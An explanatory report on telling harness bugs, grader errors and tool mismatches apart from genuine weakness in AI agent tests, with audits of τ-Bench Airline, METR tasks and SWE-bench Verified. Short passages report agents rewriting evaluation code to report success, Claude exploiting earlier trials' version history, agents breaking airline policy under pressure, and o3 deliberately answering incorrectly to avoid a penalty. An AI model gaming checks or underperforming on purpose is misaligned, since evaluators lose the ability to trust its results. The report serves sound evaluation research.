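# Telling harness bugs and ill-fitting tools from model weakness in tests of AI agents

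## What an agent test consists of and where a failure can arise

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, searching the web, querying a database or changing a booking. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. Agent tests set tasks that require such actions and count how often the agent succeeds. A failed run scores zero whether the model chose badly or the software around it broke. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how the parts of a test fit together.

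### The parts of a test

A test starts from a *task*, which is an instruction with a criterion for success. For example, the instruction may be to move a customer's flight to Tuesday, and the criterion that the database holds the new reservation afterwards. The *model* only produces text. The *scaffold* is the program that turns it into an agent by supplying prompts and tools, running the model's tool calls and returning the results. A *tool* is a function that the model can call to act on the *environment*, which can be a machine with its files, a database, a website or a simulated service. When the run ends, a *grader* (code, another model or a person) decides whether it succeeded. The *evaluation harness* is the surrounding infrastructure that sets up tasks, starts the agent, keeps a *transcript* of everything that passed between model and tools, and computes the score.

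Sources use the word "harness" in two senses. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness from the "agent harness", another name for the scaffold. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, use "harness" for the agent's prompts, memory, tool interfaces and parsers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, call that side the scaffold and reserve "harness" for the infrastructure that hosts the agent, tracks its calls and handles grading. They add that the boundaries between components are unclear in practice, since many benchmarks ship with their own scaffolds and model providers build tool calling into their APIs.

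### A joint score

A score on such a test depends on both the model and the software around it. Zhu and colleagues call this an identification problem. A model that scores higher than another may be more capable, but it may also fit the scaffold better, have been tested before a website's contents changed, or happen to follow the grader's conventions. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI in which better scaffolds raised leading models' results on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software bugs, by as much as 20%. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, rose from 42% to 95% after bug fixes to the test and a switch to a less constrained scaffold.

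Zhu and colleagues propose running every model in one fixed scaffold. This makes comparisons between models easier to interpret, but it does not remove faults. A fussy scaffold still lowers scores most for the model that most often has trouble with it.

Whether the joint score is a problem depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company choosing a finished product can reasonably rely on a score for the whole combination. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a tight limit on the amount of text an agent may process. A limit that stops the agent halfway makes the score wrong if the test is meant to measure general skill at cyberattacks, but the limit is part of what is being tested if the evaluator wants to measure one model with one scaffold and one budget.

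The software around a model can also raise its score. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials, and Kirgis and colleagues list agents that rewrote the evaluation code so that it reported success. Such inflation needs its own audits. This report focuses on deflation, where a capable model scores too low.

### The path of one tool call

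If an agent's task is to book a flight, its booking tool might be part of the scaffold, or it might run on a separate server that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which servers offer tools and data to AI applications. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the official specification that covers tools, describes the exchange. A *client* on the agent's side sends the server a `tools/list` request, receives the tool definitions and passes them to the model. When the model selects a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result or an error. The protocol covers only this exchange. Whoever builds the test still handles prompts, memory and grading, so a call takes much the same path with or without MCP.

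The path begins when the scaffold puts each *tool definition* into the prompt, before the model has done anything. A definition consists of a name, a description and a *schema*, which is a formal statement of the tool's arguments and their types. The model has no other information about the tool, apart from what it absorbed in training. Model providers differ in the definitions they accept. According to Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI's interface allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in a function name, up to 64 characters. The MCP specification also allows dots, and up to 128 characters, so one of its own examples of a valid name, `admin.tools.list`, breaks OpenAI's rule. If a scaffold responds to the rejection by silently leaving out a booking tool, the model has no means of making the booking, and the transcript shows an agent that gives up or improvises.

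The model then writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments. Some of the arguments come from earlier results. MCP has no protocol-level session, so a server that keeps a shopping basket open between calls has to return an identifier for it, and the model has to repeat that identifier in each call. In a long run, the history may outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the scaffold must then discard or compress some of it. The simplest method is to drop the oldest messages. If one of them contained the basket's identifier, the model can only guess it or open a new basket, and anyone who reads just the last few turns will attribute the failure to the model's poor memory.

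Next, software has to recognise the call. Leading commercial models make calls through their provider's own function-calling interface. Many smaller or open models instead write the call into their ordinary output as JSON, a text format for structured data, and the scaffold extracts it. Zhu and colleagues note that if such a call contains a trailing comma, a strict parser records a failed call, while a permissive one recovers the request from the same output and the run continues. The comma is the model's mistake, but it should not decide the result of a test of whether an agent can book a flight.

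Once parsed, the call reaches the tool, which can itself be faulty. Kirgis and colleagues found an example in τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and edits a simulated airline's database. A tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price, so an agent that called it correctly still failed to deliver the upgrade. Sometimes the defect is in the machine the tool runs on. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research laboratory, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default set-up lacked. Kirgis and colleagues also report that tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. A tool-use error can equally be the model's own mistake, so that figure does not show how often the tools were at fault.

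The scaffold may shorten or reformat the tool's result before passing it to the model. If a search returns 200 flights and the scaffold keeps the first 50, it may cut the only suitable flight. Errors may also fail to reach the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two kinds of error. A *tool execution error* comes back as an ordinary result with a field called `isError` set to true and a message that the model can act on. A *protocol error* signals a problem with the request itself, such as the name of a tool that does not exist. The MCP specification recommends that clients pass execution errors to the model, but only permits them to pass on protocol errors. MCP's *Errors*, a documentation page for developers who build MCP servers, describes a protocol error as one that the model never sees.

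The difference matters for the flight booking. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a developer's proposal to amend the protocol, considers a booking tool that rejects past dates. The tool's schema can specify the format of a date but not that it must be in the future. If the server reports the rejection as a protocol error, the model never sees the explanation, submits another past date and eventually fails a task it might have completed with one sentence of feedback. According to the proposal, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, would typically send dates in 2024 and repeat the same call three times. This is a developer's observation, not a measured failure rate, but the maintainers accepted the change, and the specification of July 2026 lists invalid inputs among the execution errors.

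At the end of the run, the grader checks either the agent's answer or the state it left behind. In the flight example from Anthropic's guide, an agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the grader should check whether the database contains a reservation. Checking the state prevents an empty claim from passing, but the grader can still be wrong. In τ-Bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues found type errors that led the grader to reject correct actions. For example, a program with this kind of error may compare the number 50 with the text "50", find them unequal, and record a failure even though the agent did everything right.

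### Faults, mismatches and limits

A *harness fault* is a defect outside the model that changes the result of a run. It can be in the scaffold, the evaluation harness, the environment, a tool or the grader. The cabin upgrade that changed only the price is an example. The defect should be repaired, and the failure should not count against the model.

An *interface mismatch* is harder to see because nothing is broken. The tool works as built, but the model uses it as if it worked differently. Suppose the booking tool reads 03/04/2027 as 3 April, as its description states, and a model that usually puts the month first enters this string for 4 March. The tool accepts the date and reports success, but the passenger's ticket is for the wrong day.

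The psychologist J. J. Gibson coined *affordance* for the actions that the world makes possible for a particular person or animal, and Donald Norman brought the term into design in 1988. In *Affordances and Design*, Norman explains that he should have written "perceived affordance", since designers care more about what users believe they can do than about what is actually possible. In an agent test, then, a tool's affordance covers both what the tool lets the model do and what its form leads the model to expect.

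Norman advised designers to follow convention and thought that those who break with it are doomed to fail, even when their method is better. A model learns its conventions in training, and they may differ from those of the programmer who wrote the tool. In a September 2025 post on building tools, Anthropic urged developers to design tools and MCP servers for agents rather than as they would for other developers. Whether a mismatch should count against the model is debatable, since the model in the date example could have read the description more carefully. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent copes with a company's existing systems should probably count the failure, while one who wants to know whether the model can plan a trip should change the tool and rerun the test.

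A *genuine model limit* is a failure that remains when the task and grader are sound, resources suffice, and the tools work and suit the model. Kirgis and colleagues give an example from the τ-Bench tasks in which they had found no errors. In 13 of these tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy, and some agents granted a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy ruled out. GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to do so as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both are older models, and another language model judged the results. But repairing a tool would not have prevented these failures, because the agents had the policy and acted against it.

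### Why long runs are exposed

A fault that strikes one call in a hundred is tolerable in a test that needs two or three calls, but it ruins many runs in a longer test. If each call has a probability *p* of a fault that ruins the run, and a run needs *n* calls, a model that would always succeed in a sound test passes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 50, this is 0.99^50 = 0.605, so a flawless model fails about two runs in five. At 100 calls it passes only 37% of the time. To limit ruined runs to 5% at 50 calls, the evaluator would need a fault rate of about one in a thousand.

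Measures of reliability fall further. One such measure, *pass^k*, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task. For this flawless model, pass^5 is 0.605^5, or about 8%.

The arithmetic assumes that faults are independent and that the agent cannot recover from them. Agents sometimes recover, particularly when they receive a clear error message. If the agent works around half of the faults, the effective fault rate falls to 0.5% and the pass rate at 50 calls rises to 78%.

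Dependence between faults can raise or lower the pass rate. If the same 1% of calls fail, but all of them fall in one run out of a hundred because a single machine ran out of memory, the model passes 99% of the time. If every run must call a broken tool once, only one call in 50 fails, but no run passes. Anthropic's guide warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources produce correlated failures across trials. Repeating the test does not average them out, because the same fault affects every repetition.

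## Spotting suspect failures and reading the transcripts

Even a modest test produces more text than a team can read. Automated safety tests at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, generate thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, according to its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025). The table of scores takes almost no effort to search, so an evaluator can use it to choose which runs to read.

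### Warning signs

When a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is usually broken, according to Anthropic. A model's output varies between attempts, so it should occasionally succeed on a hard but sound task. Even a model with a 3% chance of success per attempt has only a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.97^100 = 0.048). Five failures in a row are much weaker evidence of a broken task, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time has the same 5% chance of producing them (0.55^5 = 0.050). The task may also be sound but too hard for the model, and some designers aim for that. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) recommends that leading models start at 0.1% to 10% on a new test, and on such a test many sound tasks will show no successes.

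A related sign is a success rate under 5% across all agents, which Kirgis and colleagues used to pick out suspect tasks. Models from different developers have different weaknesses, so if they all fail a task, the cause may be something they shared, such as the instructions, the tools or the grader. But models can also share a weakness, and the threshold is of little use when a whole test is hard. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,730 runs with nine models on nine tests. On one of these, SciCode, which asks agents to implement scientific algorithms, accuracy never reached 10%. A low success rate on a task is more informative when the same agents do well on neighbouring tasks.

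A task is also suspect when stronger models fail it more often than weaker ones, because it may be penalising something that stronger models do better. Anthropic gives an example from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Several METR tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

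Such a reversal can also arise by chance when there are few runs per task, or because a model that is stronger on one test may be weaker on another. Kapoor and colleagues ranked their models on each test and found an average correlation of 0.46 between the rankings. Between AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, and CORE-Bench, the correlation was 0.07, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. An evaluator should therefore judge a model's strength by its scores on the rest of the same test.

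Identical error text in the runs of different models is easy to search for. Different models tend to write different commands, so when they all receive the same message, the cause is often something they share. Kapoor and colleagues found that several scaffolds broke when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini without support for the `stop` argument, which those scaffolds sent with their requests. But the message may be a correct response to a habit the models have in common. SciCode's environment forbids importing `numpy.random`, a common source of random numbers in Python, and any model that tries it gets an error. One agent read the error, switched to Python's own `random` module and succeeded.

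Runs that end abruptly, without a final answer, may have crashed or hit a limit on time, steps or cost. Some hit a provider's limit on the rate of requests. Kapoor and colleagues warn that if the scaffold neither retries nor reports the error, the evaluation records a wrong answer even though the model never got to finish. But some models stop too soon on their own. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sorted failed runs by the earliest stage that went wrong. For Nemotron-3 30B, the smaller of two Nemotron models in the study, 56.3% of failed runs went wrong before the agent had found the right file. This share rose to 73.8% when the researchers removed the scaffold's planning component and to 76.6% when they removed its predefined tools. They link this rise to the model ending its runs prematurely. In most of its failed runs, the larger Nemotron-3 550B found the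 right file and lines but went wrong in writing the fix. An early stop can therefore be the model's own behaviour and still depend on the scaffold.

A simulated user is another shared part of a test that can fail, and its failures rarely produce an error message. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user reveals the requirements of a programming job over several turns. A language model labelled the causes of failure in 287 failed runs, and about 12% of the labels marked a requirement that the simulated user had never mentioned. The agents could hardly have met those requirements. A run could receive several labels, so the 12% is not a share of failed runs. Singapore AISI (2026) reports that some simulated users reversed roles with the agent in a joint exercise by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes. Anyone who reads the conversation can notice this kind of failure, but it doesn't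 stand out in a table of scores.

### Reading transcripts systematically

*Transcript analysis*, also called log analysis, is the systematic study of what agents received, did and produced. Reading a few failed runs is a good start. Anthropic's test is whether the failures seem fair, meaning the reader can see what the agent got wrong and why. When there are thousands of runs, evaluators use language models to read them. Transluce's Docent takes a criterion in plain language and has a model search transcripts for runs that meet it. The user can then revise the criterion and search again. Inspect Scout is a similar open-source tool, and UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains step by step how to use it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built similar tools to find agents that cheat, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI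 Agent Evaluations*.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that the evaluator first choose a specific question, because the question determines how much proof is needed. "Why did the agent fail?" is too broad to label consistently, but two readers can compare their answers to "Did the agent follow the written policy and still receive a fail?" An evaluator looking for a rare and obvious event, such as a deleted database, should mainly avoid missing cases and can accept false alarms, which a person can quickly dismiss. But both kinds of error bias an estimate of how much a fault lowers a score.

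The log must contain all of the agent's instructions, which may be spread over the test, the scaffold and the model provider's own prompt. In AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues found that the task told the agent to return a blank answer if it could not find the information, while the scaffold told it to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models followed the scaffold and wrote an explanation of why they were abstaining, which the grader treated as an attempted answer. A reader who saw only the task's instructions would conclude that the models had ignored them. The log should also record why the run stopped, along with the grader's input, criteria and decision.

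Next, the evaluator writes a *rubric*, a plain-language procedure for applying a label. Kirgis and colleagues suggest starting with a general question, reading example transcripts to find cases that could confuse a reader, and then narrowing the question into conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient. Anthropic advises letting a model that acts as judge answer "Unknown" when the evidence is missing, so that it does not invent a verdict. It also suggests using a separate judge for each aspect of a run.

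People must check the labels before relying on them. They should read runs from each class, preferably runs that nobody used to write the rubric. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that deserve the flag, and *recall* is the share of deserving cases that the judge flagged. Kapoor and colleagues checked three of their Docent rubrics this way and found precision of 0.87, 0.94 and 1.00 on samples of 31 to 49 flagged runs. They did not measure recall, because that would have required reading long transcripts that the judge did not flag.

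The last step is to compare how often the label occurs in failed and passed runs, which requires reading both. If a supposed cause of failure is just as common in passed runs, either the rubric picks up the wrong thing or the behaviour rarely decides the result.

### Do tool errors cause half of all failures?

Such a comparison changes the meaning of the previous section's figure that tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues took this figure from two sources, neither of which shows that the errors caused the failures.

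*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a test of long programming tasks, used GPT-5 to read the last 20 turns of each unresolved run and choose one main reason for the failure. Tool errors made up 42.0% of the reasons for Qwen3 32B, the highest share of any model, and 38.8% for Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 saw no successful runs, so the analysis cannot show how often agents made similar errors and recovered. Part of Qwen's figure may reflect a strict parser, because Deng and colleagues extracted the tool calls of open-weight models from their text.

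The other source, the study by Kapoor and colleagues, does include passed runs. It used GPT-5 to check 1,634 transcripts from three tests against rubrics for tool-use failures and for *environmental barriers*, such as a crashed browser, a missing file or a package that would not install.

| Test | Label | Share of failed runs | Share of passed runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Tool-use failure | 32.1% | 24.5% | 1.31 |
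| AssistantBench | Environmental barrier | 56.4% | 2.3% | 24.52 |
| SciCode | Tool-use failure | 97.7% | 100% | 0.98 |
| SciCode | Environmental barrier | 43.8% | 28.0% | 1.56 |
| CORE-Bench | Tool-use failure | 89.7% | 83.9% | 1.07 |
| CORE-Bench | Environmental barrier | 40.3% | 10.6% | 3.80 |

On SciCode and CORE-Bench, well over half of the failed runs contain a tool-use failure, but so do nearly all the passed runs. (A SciCode run counts as passed here if the agent solved at least one subtask.) A run gets this label even if the agent recovers, for example by reading the error and correcting a mistyped command.

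Judging by other figures in the study, about 28% of the CORE-Bench runs passed. By a rough calculation, runs with a tool-use failure therefore failed about 73% of the time, and runs without one about 62%. If the tool-use failures caused the whole difference, removing them would have prevented about 14% of the failed runs, although they were present in 90% of those runs.

Tool errors are still associated with failure. Kapoor and colleagues also fitted a regression that held the test, model, task and run length constant. A tool-use failure multiplied the odds of success by 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.84). An agent that would otherwise pass half the time would then pass about 36% of the time. The regression cannot rule out the possibility that agents make more bad calls when they are already off track.

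The CORE-Bench rubric for tool use counts the agent's improper use of tools and excludes real environment constraints, so the 89.7% mostly reflects the model's mistakes and is weak evidence of broken tools. People checked three of the rubrics, but not the ones for tool use or barriers.

Environmental barriers separate failed from passed runs much better, and they are closer to the harness faults an evaluator is looking for. The ratio of 24.52 on AssistantBench is partly due to the rubric's definition, which covers only runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs can hardly pass. The ratio of 3.80 on CORE-Bench is better evidence because the rubric there has no such condition.

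To establish a cause, an evaluator would have to save the state of the agent and its environment at the moment of the error, correct the error and continue the run. Kapoor and colleagues describe this method but could not use it because it required too much computation.

### The τ-Bench Airline study

In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues applied transcript analysis to τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service test with 50 tasks. They used runs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all in the same simple scaffold. They first looked for tasks with under 5% success across all agents and for tasks that more capable agents failed relatively more often. These tasks helped them write a rubric, which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then applied in Docent. The judges received the agent's instructions, the transcript and the answer key, and followed five steps:

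1. Check that the test marked the run as a failure. If not, stop.
2. Check whether the agent complied with the airline's written policy. If it clearly broke a rule, stop. Treat small deviations as compliant where the policy is ambiguous.
3. Check whether the agent reasonably followed the customer's instructions. If it ignored a core request and ambiguity does not explain this, stop.
4. Look for a defect in the task. The answer key may contradict the policy, it may depend on data that the tools did not return, or the request may allow several reasonable readings of which the key accepts one.
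5. Blame the task only if the run failed, the agent passed both checks on its conduct, and a defect from step 4 best explains the failure.

The order of the steps protects against excuses. A defect in the answer key does not clear an agent that also broke the policy.

The researchers then checked every task by hand and found flaws in 25 of the 50. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy. Several answer keys, for example, required the agent to cancel a booking that the policy did not let it cancel. Eight had ambiguous instructions, such as a request that depended on an undefined "wasted" certificate, and in some of these the simulated customer strayed from the script. The last eight had errors in the database, a tool or the grader, including the faulty cabin upgrade.

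A separate review by researchers at Amazon, which Kirgis and colleagues found only after finishing their own, flagged 24 tasks as faulty. The two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance, and 20 of those 41 were tasks both had flagged. This is good evidence that many of the flaws are real, though the nine disagreements show that careful reviewers still differ about what counts as a flaw.

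The model judges were good at finding flawed tasks and poor at clearing sound ones. Measured against the manual check, they performed as follows:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Amazon researchers | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

GPT-5 missed only two of the 25 flawed tasks but wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Requiring both judges to agree would still have left at least six false alarms, because they agreed in flagging 29 tasks and only 23 of the tasks GPT-5 flagged were flawed. The recall figures may also be somewhat too high, since the people who made the reference list already had the judges' results.

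False alarms would be a bigger problem on a test with fewer flawed tasks. Suppose only 10 tasks in 100 are flawed and GPT-5 makes errors at the same rates. It would flag about nine of the flawed tasks and 43 of the 90 sound ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Kirgis and colleagues defend model judges by arguing that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That may be true, but their figures support using such judges to decide what a person reads, not which tasks to drop.

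For each task, the researchers estimated pass^5 as the share of all possible sets of five runs in which every run succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs, this is 126 of 252 sets, or 50%. Their main result is that pass^5, averaged over the 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they excluded the flawed tasks. They conclude that the original test brought out only about half of what the agents could do.

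The numbers do not establish that much. If the first average covers all 50 tasks, the 25 excluded tasks must have averaged about 1.6%, because (40.0 + 1.6)/2 = 20.8. Removing half the tasks nearly doubles the mean whenever agents score almost zero on them, even if those tasks are sound and just very hard. The search also began with tasks that agents rarely passed, so a hard task with a minor flaw was more likely to be suspected than an easy task with the same flaw.

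The excluded tasks may have been possible despite their pass^5 of 1.6%. An agent that passes a task 44% of the time has a pass^5 of 0.44^5, or about 1.6%. A simulated customer who misleads the agent in half of the conversations could produce such a figure.

The evidence against the 25 tasks is therefore the manual check and the overlap with the Amazon review. An answer key that contradicts the policy is wrong regardless of how many agents fail the task. The study does not show how many of the tasks agents would pass after repair. Finding out would require repairing them and running the agents again. If agents passed the repaired tasks as often as the other 25, the true average would be 40%, as the researchers' conclusion implies. If the repaired tasks were hard and agents passed only 10% of them, the average would be 25%.

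### Refusals

Some runs fail because the model declines to do the task. In a 2025 case study, UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its tests, and its preliminary results included refusals and faults in tool use among the quality issues. Kirgis and colleagues describe two forms of refusal that the institute found in a cybersecurity test. In a *hard refusal* the model abruptly ended the evaluation, and in a *soft refusal* it stopped engaging with the task, often without explanation. Both counted as failures, so the institute had been underestimating what the models could do. Without the transcripts, its researchers might have concluded that the models lacked the technical skill for cyberattacks.

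Refusals are a separate category of outcome from bugs and model weakness. A model that refuses has not tried the task, so the refusal is not evidence of inability, and the scaffold, the tools and the grader may all have worked as intended. Developers train models to decline some requests, and a refusal in a test of hacking skills may be the behaviour they wanted. How to count refusals depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know how many of its security checks an agent will complete should count a refusal as a failure, because the work did not get done. A government institute that wants to know how dangerous a model could be if misused should not count it as one, because an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

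Deleting the refused runs can make a model look too capable, because it may refuse the most harmful tasks most often, and those may also be the hardest. It is better to report the number of refusals next to the passes and failures.

Hard refusals are fairly easy to find, since the run is short and the last message usually declines the request. A soft refusal can look as if the model has run out of ideas. An evaluator can check whether the agent stopped after several serious attempts or before trying an obvious next step, and whether it takes similar steps on tasks with a harmless purpose. Deliberate underperformance is even harder to recognise, because the agent keeps working and submits a wrong answer. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. Only the model's reasoning revealed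 the cause, so an evaluator who couldn't see it would have counted the answers as ordinary mistakes.

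## Checking the task and the grader

The grader is the easiest part of a test to check because it needs only the agent's final answer or the state in which the agent left the environment. If the evaluation harness saved these, the evaluator can correct the grader and rescore old runs without running the agents again. Faulty instructions take more work to correct. An agent that received a wrong instruction may have done the wrong work, so the evaluator has to run it again to see what it would have done with the right one.

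### Five checks

The evaluator should first run a *reference solution*, one known to be correct, in a fresh copy of the environment and score the result with the same grader used for the agents. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, since it shows that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts a correct solution. If the reference solution fails, agents' failures on that task are little evidence of model weakness until somebody finds out why it failed.

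You learn less when the reference solution passes the grader than when it fails, because the same person often wrote the instructions, the reference and the grader, and made the same assumptions in all of them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. One instruction told the agent to analyse a file called `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. The grader compares an agent's output with the reference's output, so the reference passes, and an agent that analyses the file named in the instructions fails. Several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch.

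The evaluator should therefore also submit correct solutions that differ from the reference, such as the same number with fewer decimals, the same list in another order, or the same calculation done with another library. Ideally, whoever writes them has seen only the instructions. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Their correct solutions can be used to test the grader, and if it rejects one, the fault is easy to see.

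In most tasks, the grader should fail both an empty answer and an environment that the agent never touched. A few tasks are exceptions, such as when a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids and the agent should leave the database alone. A grader that checks only the database can't distinguish an agent that applied the policy from one that crashed on its first step, so it needs a second check, perhaps of what the agent told the customer. Submitting empty answers is worthwhile even for an evaluator who suspects that scores are too low, because loosening a strict grader may let wrong answers through, and an empty answer is the simplest one to try.

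Next, a person regrades a sample of saved failed runs without seeing the grader's reasons. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict, so two people should regrade at least some of the same runs.

The sample should include passes as well, because a review of failures alone can find reasons to raise a score but not to lower it. METR reviewed failed runs by an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problematic tasks, which were ambiguous or assumed that the agent could do something its tools did not allow. METR reports results as a *time horizon*, the length of task (in human expert time) at which an agent should succeed half the time. Excluding the seven tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because it looked only at failures.

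Graders sometimes pass work that a person would reject. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by now an old model, passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of real software issues. Reviewers read some of its submissions and found none that could be merged as is. The tests mainly checked whether the code worked, while the reviewers judged whether it was ready to merge, so part of the gap comes from the reviewers' stricter standard. But the 38% would have badly misled a team that wanted to know how much finished work the agent could deliver.

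The slowest check, and probably the most productive, is to go through the grader line by line and find the sentence in the instructions that states each requirement. When experts revised questions in BIXBench, a bioinformatics test, Tu and colleagues counted 24 separate issues, of which 21 were missing or ambiguous information in the question. Some details can be left unstated because the agent can look them up, such as the name of a column in a data file, but it can't look up which of two defensible statistical methods the question's author had in mind.

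### Common faults

Numerical tolerances are often too tight. Anthropic mentions that a grader in CORE-Bench, which tests agents on reproducing published research, penalised 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, even though 96.12 is correct to two decimals. If the instructions do not fix the number of decimals, the grader should accept any reasonable rounding. If the calculation involves random numbers, the evaluator can run the reference solution with several seeds to see how much the results vary. The tolerance should cover that variation but exclude the results of known mistakes, such as using the wrong column.

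Another fault is that the tests assume a file path the task never states. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of technical work on the command line, found that a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. An agent that saved a working script elsewhere failed. If the harness kept the files, the evaluator can copy the script to the expected place and grade it again. The instructions for future runs need to state the path.

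Graders can misjudge answers when they convert them incorrectly before comparing them. Type errors in τ-Bench Airline, for example, led the grader to reject correct actions. In one BIXBench task, Tu and colleagues found that the grader's clean-up step removes a minus sign. If it does this only to the agent's answer, a correct negative number fails, and if it also does it to the key, a number with the wrong sign passes. They checked this case by hand but list it only as a possible fault. An evaluator can find such errors by printing both values and their types just before the comparison.

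Some tests accept only one implementation. A BIXBench question asked for a comparison of gene activity between a disease group and a control group. The reference solution also adjusted for the patients' sex, which the question did not mention. This adjustment can change which genes count as different, so an agent that did what the question asked could get a different answer. Similarly, a hidden software test may call a function by a name that appears only in the original programmer's fix. Anthropic also warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer did not anticipate.

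Reference answers can also go out of date. Suppose the task is to count the papers listed on a laboratory's website, and the task's author recorded 41 as the answer in January. If an agent correctly counts 44 in June, the grader rejects its answer. This problem is particularly likely in tests of web research because their sources keep changing. The evaluator can save a copy of the website and have all agents use it, or look up the answer again on the day of the test. Regrading old runs is harder, because the evaluator has to know what the website showed on the day of each run.

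### METR's threshold tasks

Such a fault can be as small as the one in some METR tasks, which told agents to reach a score but graded them on exceeding it. If a task asks for a program that gets at least 90 of 100 cases right, but the grader tests for `score > 90` instead of `score >= 90`, an agent that stops at 90 as instructed fails, while one that ignores the target and continues to 93 passes. The fault matters only when an agent can land exactly on the threshold, which is common with whole-number scores and rare with scores that have many decimals. A reference solution that scores 95 would not reveal the fault, but a correct variant that scores exactly 90 would.

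The account of this fault comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter because its own models lost points. METR revised its task suite in January 2026 and says that scoring errors were among the reasons it changed or removed tasks, but it does not mention the thresholds.

The size of the effect is unclear. The fault reportedly understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%, but METR doesn't mention this figure in its account of the revised suite or in its log of updates to time horizons. The figure could refer to the time horizon, the success rate or something else. If it refers to the time horizon, the original estimate of 122 minutes should have been about 145 (122/0.84). That is a modest correction for an estimate with a 95% confidence interval of 59 to 252 minutes.

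The fault could still distort comparisons between models. METR's intervals are wide mainly because another set of tasks might have given different results, and this uncertainty affects all models in much the same way. For example, METR found that excluding the seven problematic tasks raised the time horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28%, so their relative positions did not change. But the threshold fault affected only some models, so it can change a ranking even when the correction to each score is small.

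### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that human reviewers selected from SWE-bench to exclude unreliable ones. An agent passes a task if its change fixes the failing tests without breaking any others. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. It reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Tu and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that a single round of human review is not enough.

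The 59.4% does not apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI examined problems that models often failed, and flawed tests cause failures. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the 500, so repairing them could add at most 16.4 percentage points to any model's score. The actual gain would be smaller. Suppose a model passes 30 of the 82, fails 30 because of the flawed tests, and fails 22 because its own fix is wrong. Repairing the tests would gain it 30 problems, or 6 percentage points.

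OpenAI also reported that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores. This effect is hard to separate from that of the flawed tests. If the 82 flawed tests accepted only the original programmer's solution, a flawless model that had not been trained on those solutions would score about 84%. A model that scored higher would have to be meeting unstated requirements, by luck or because it had memorized the original fix.

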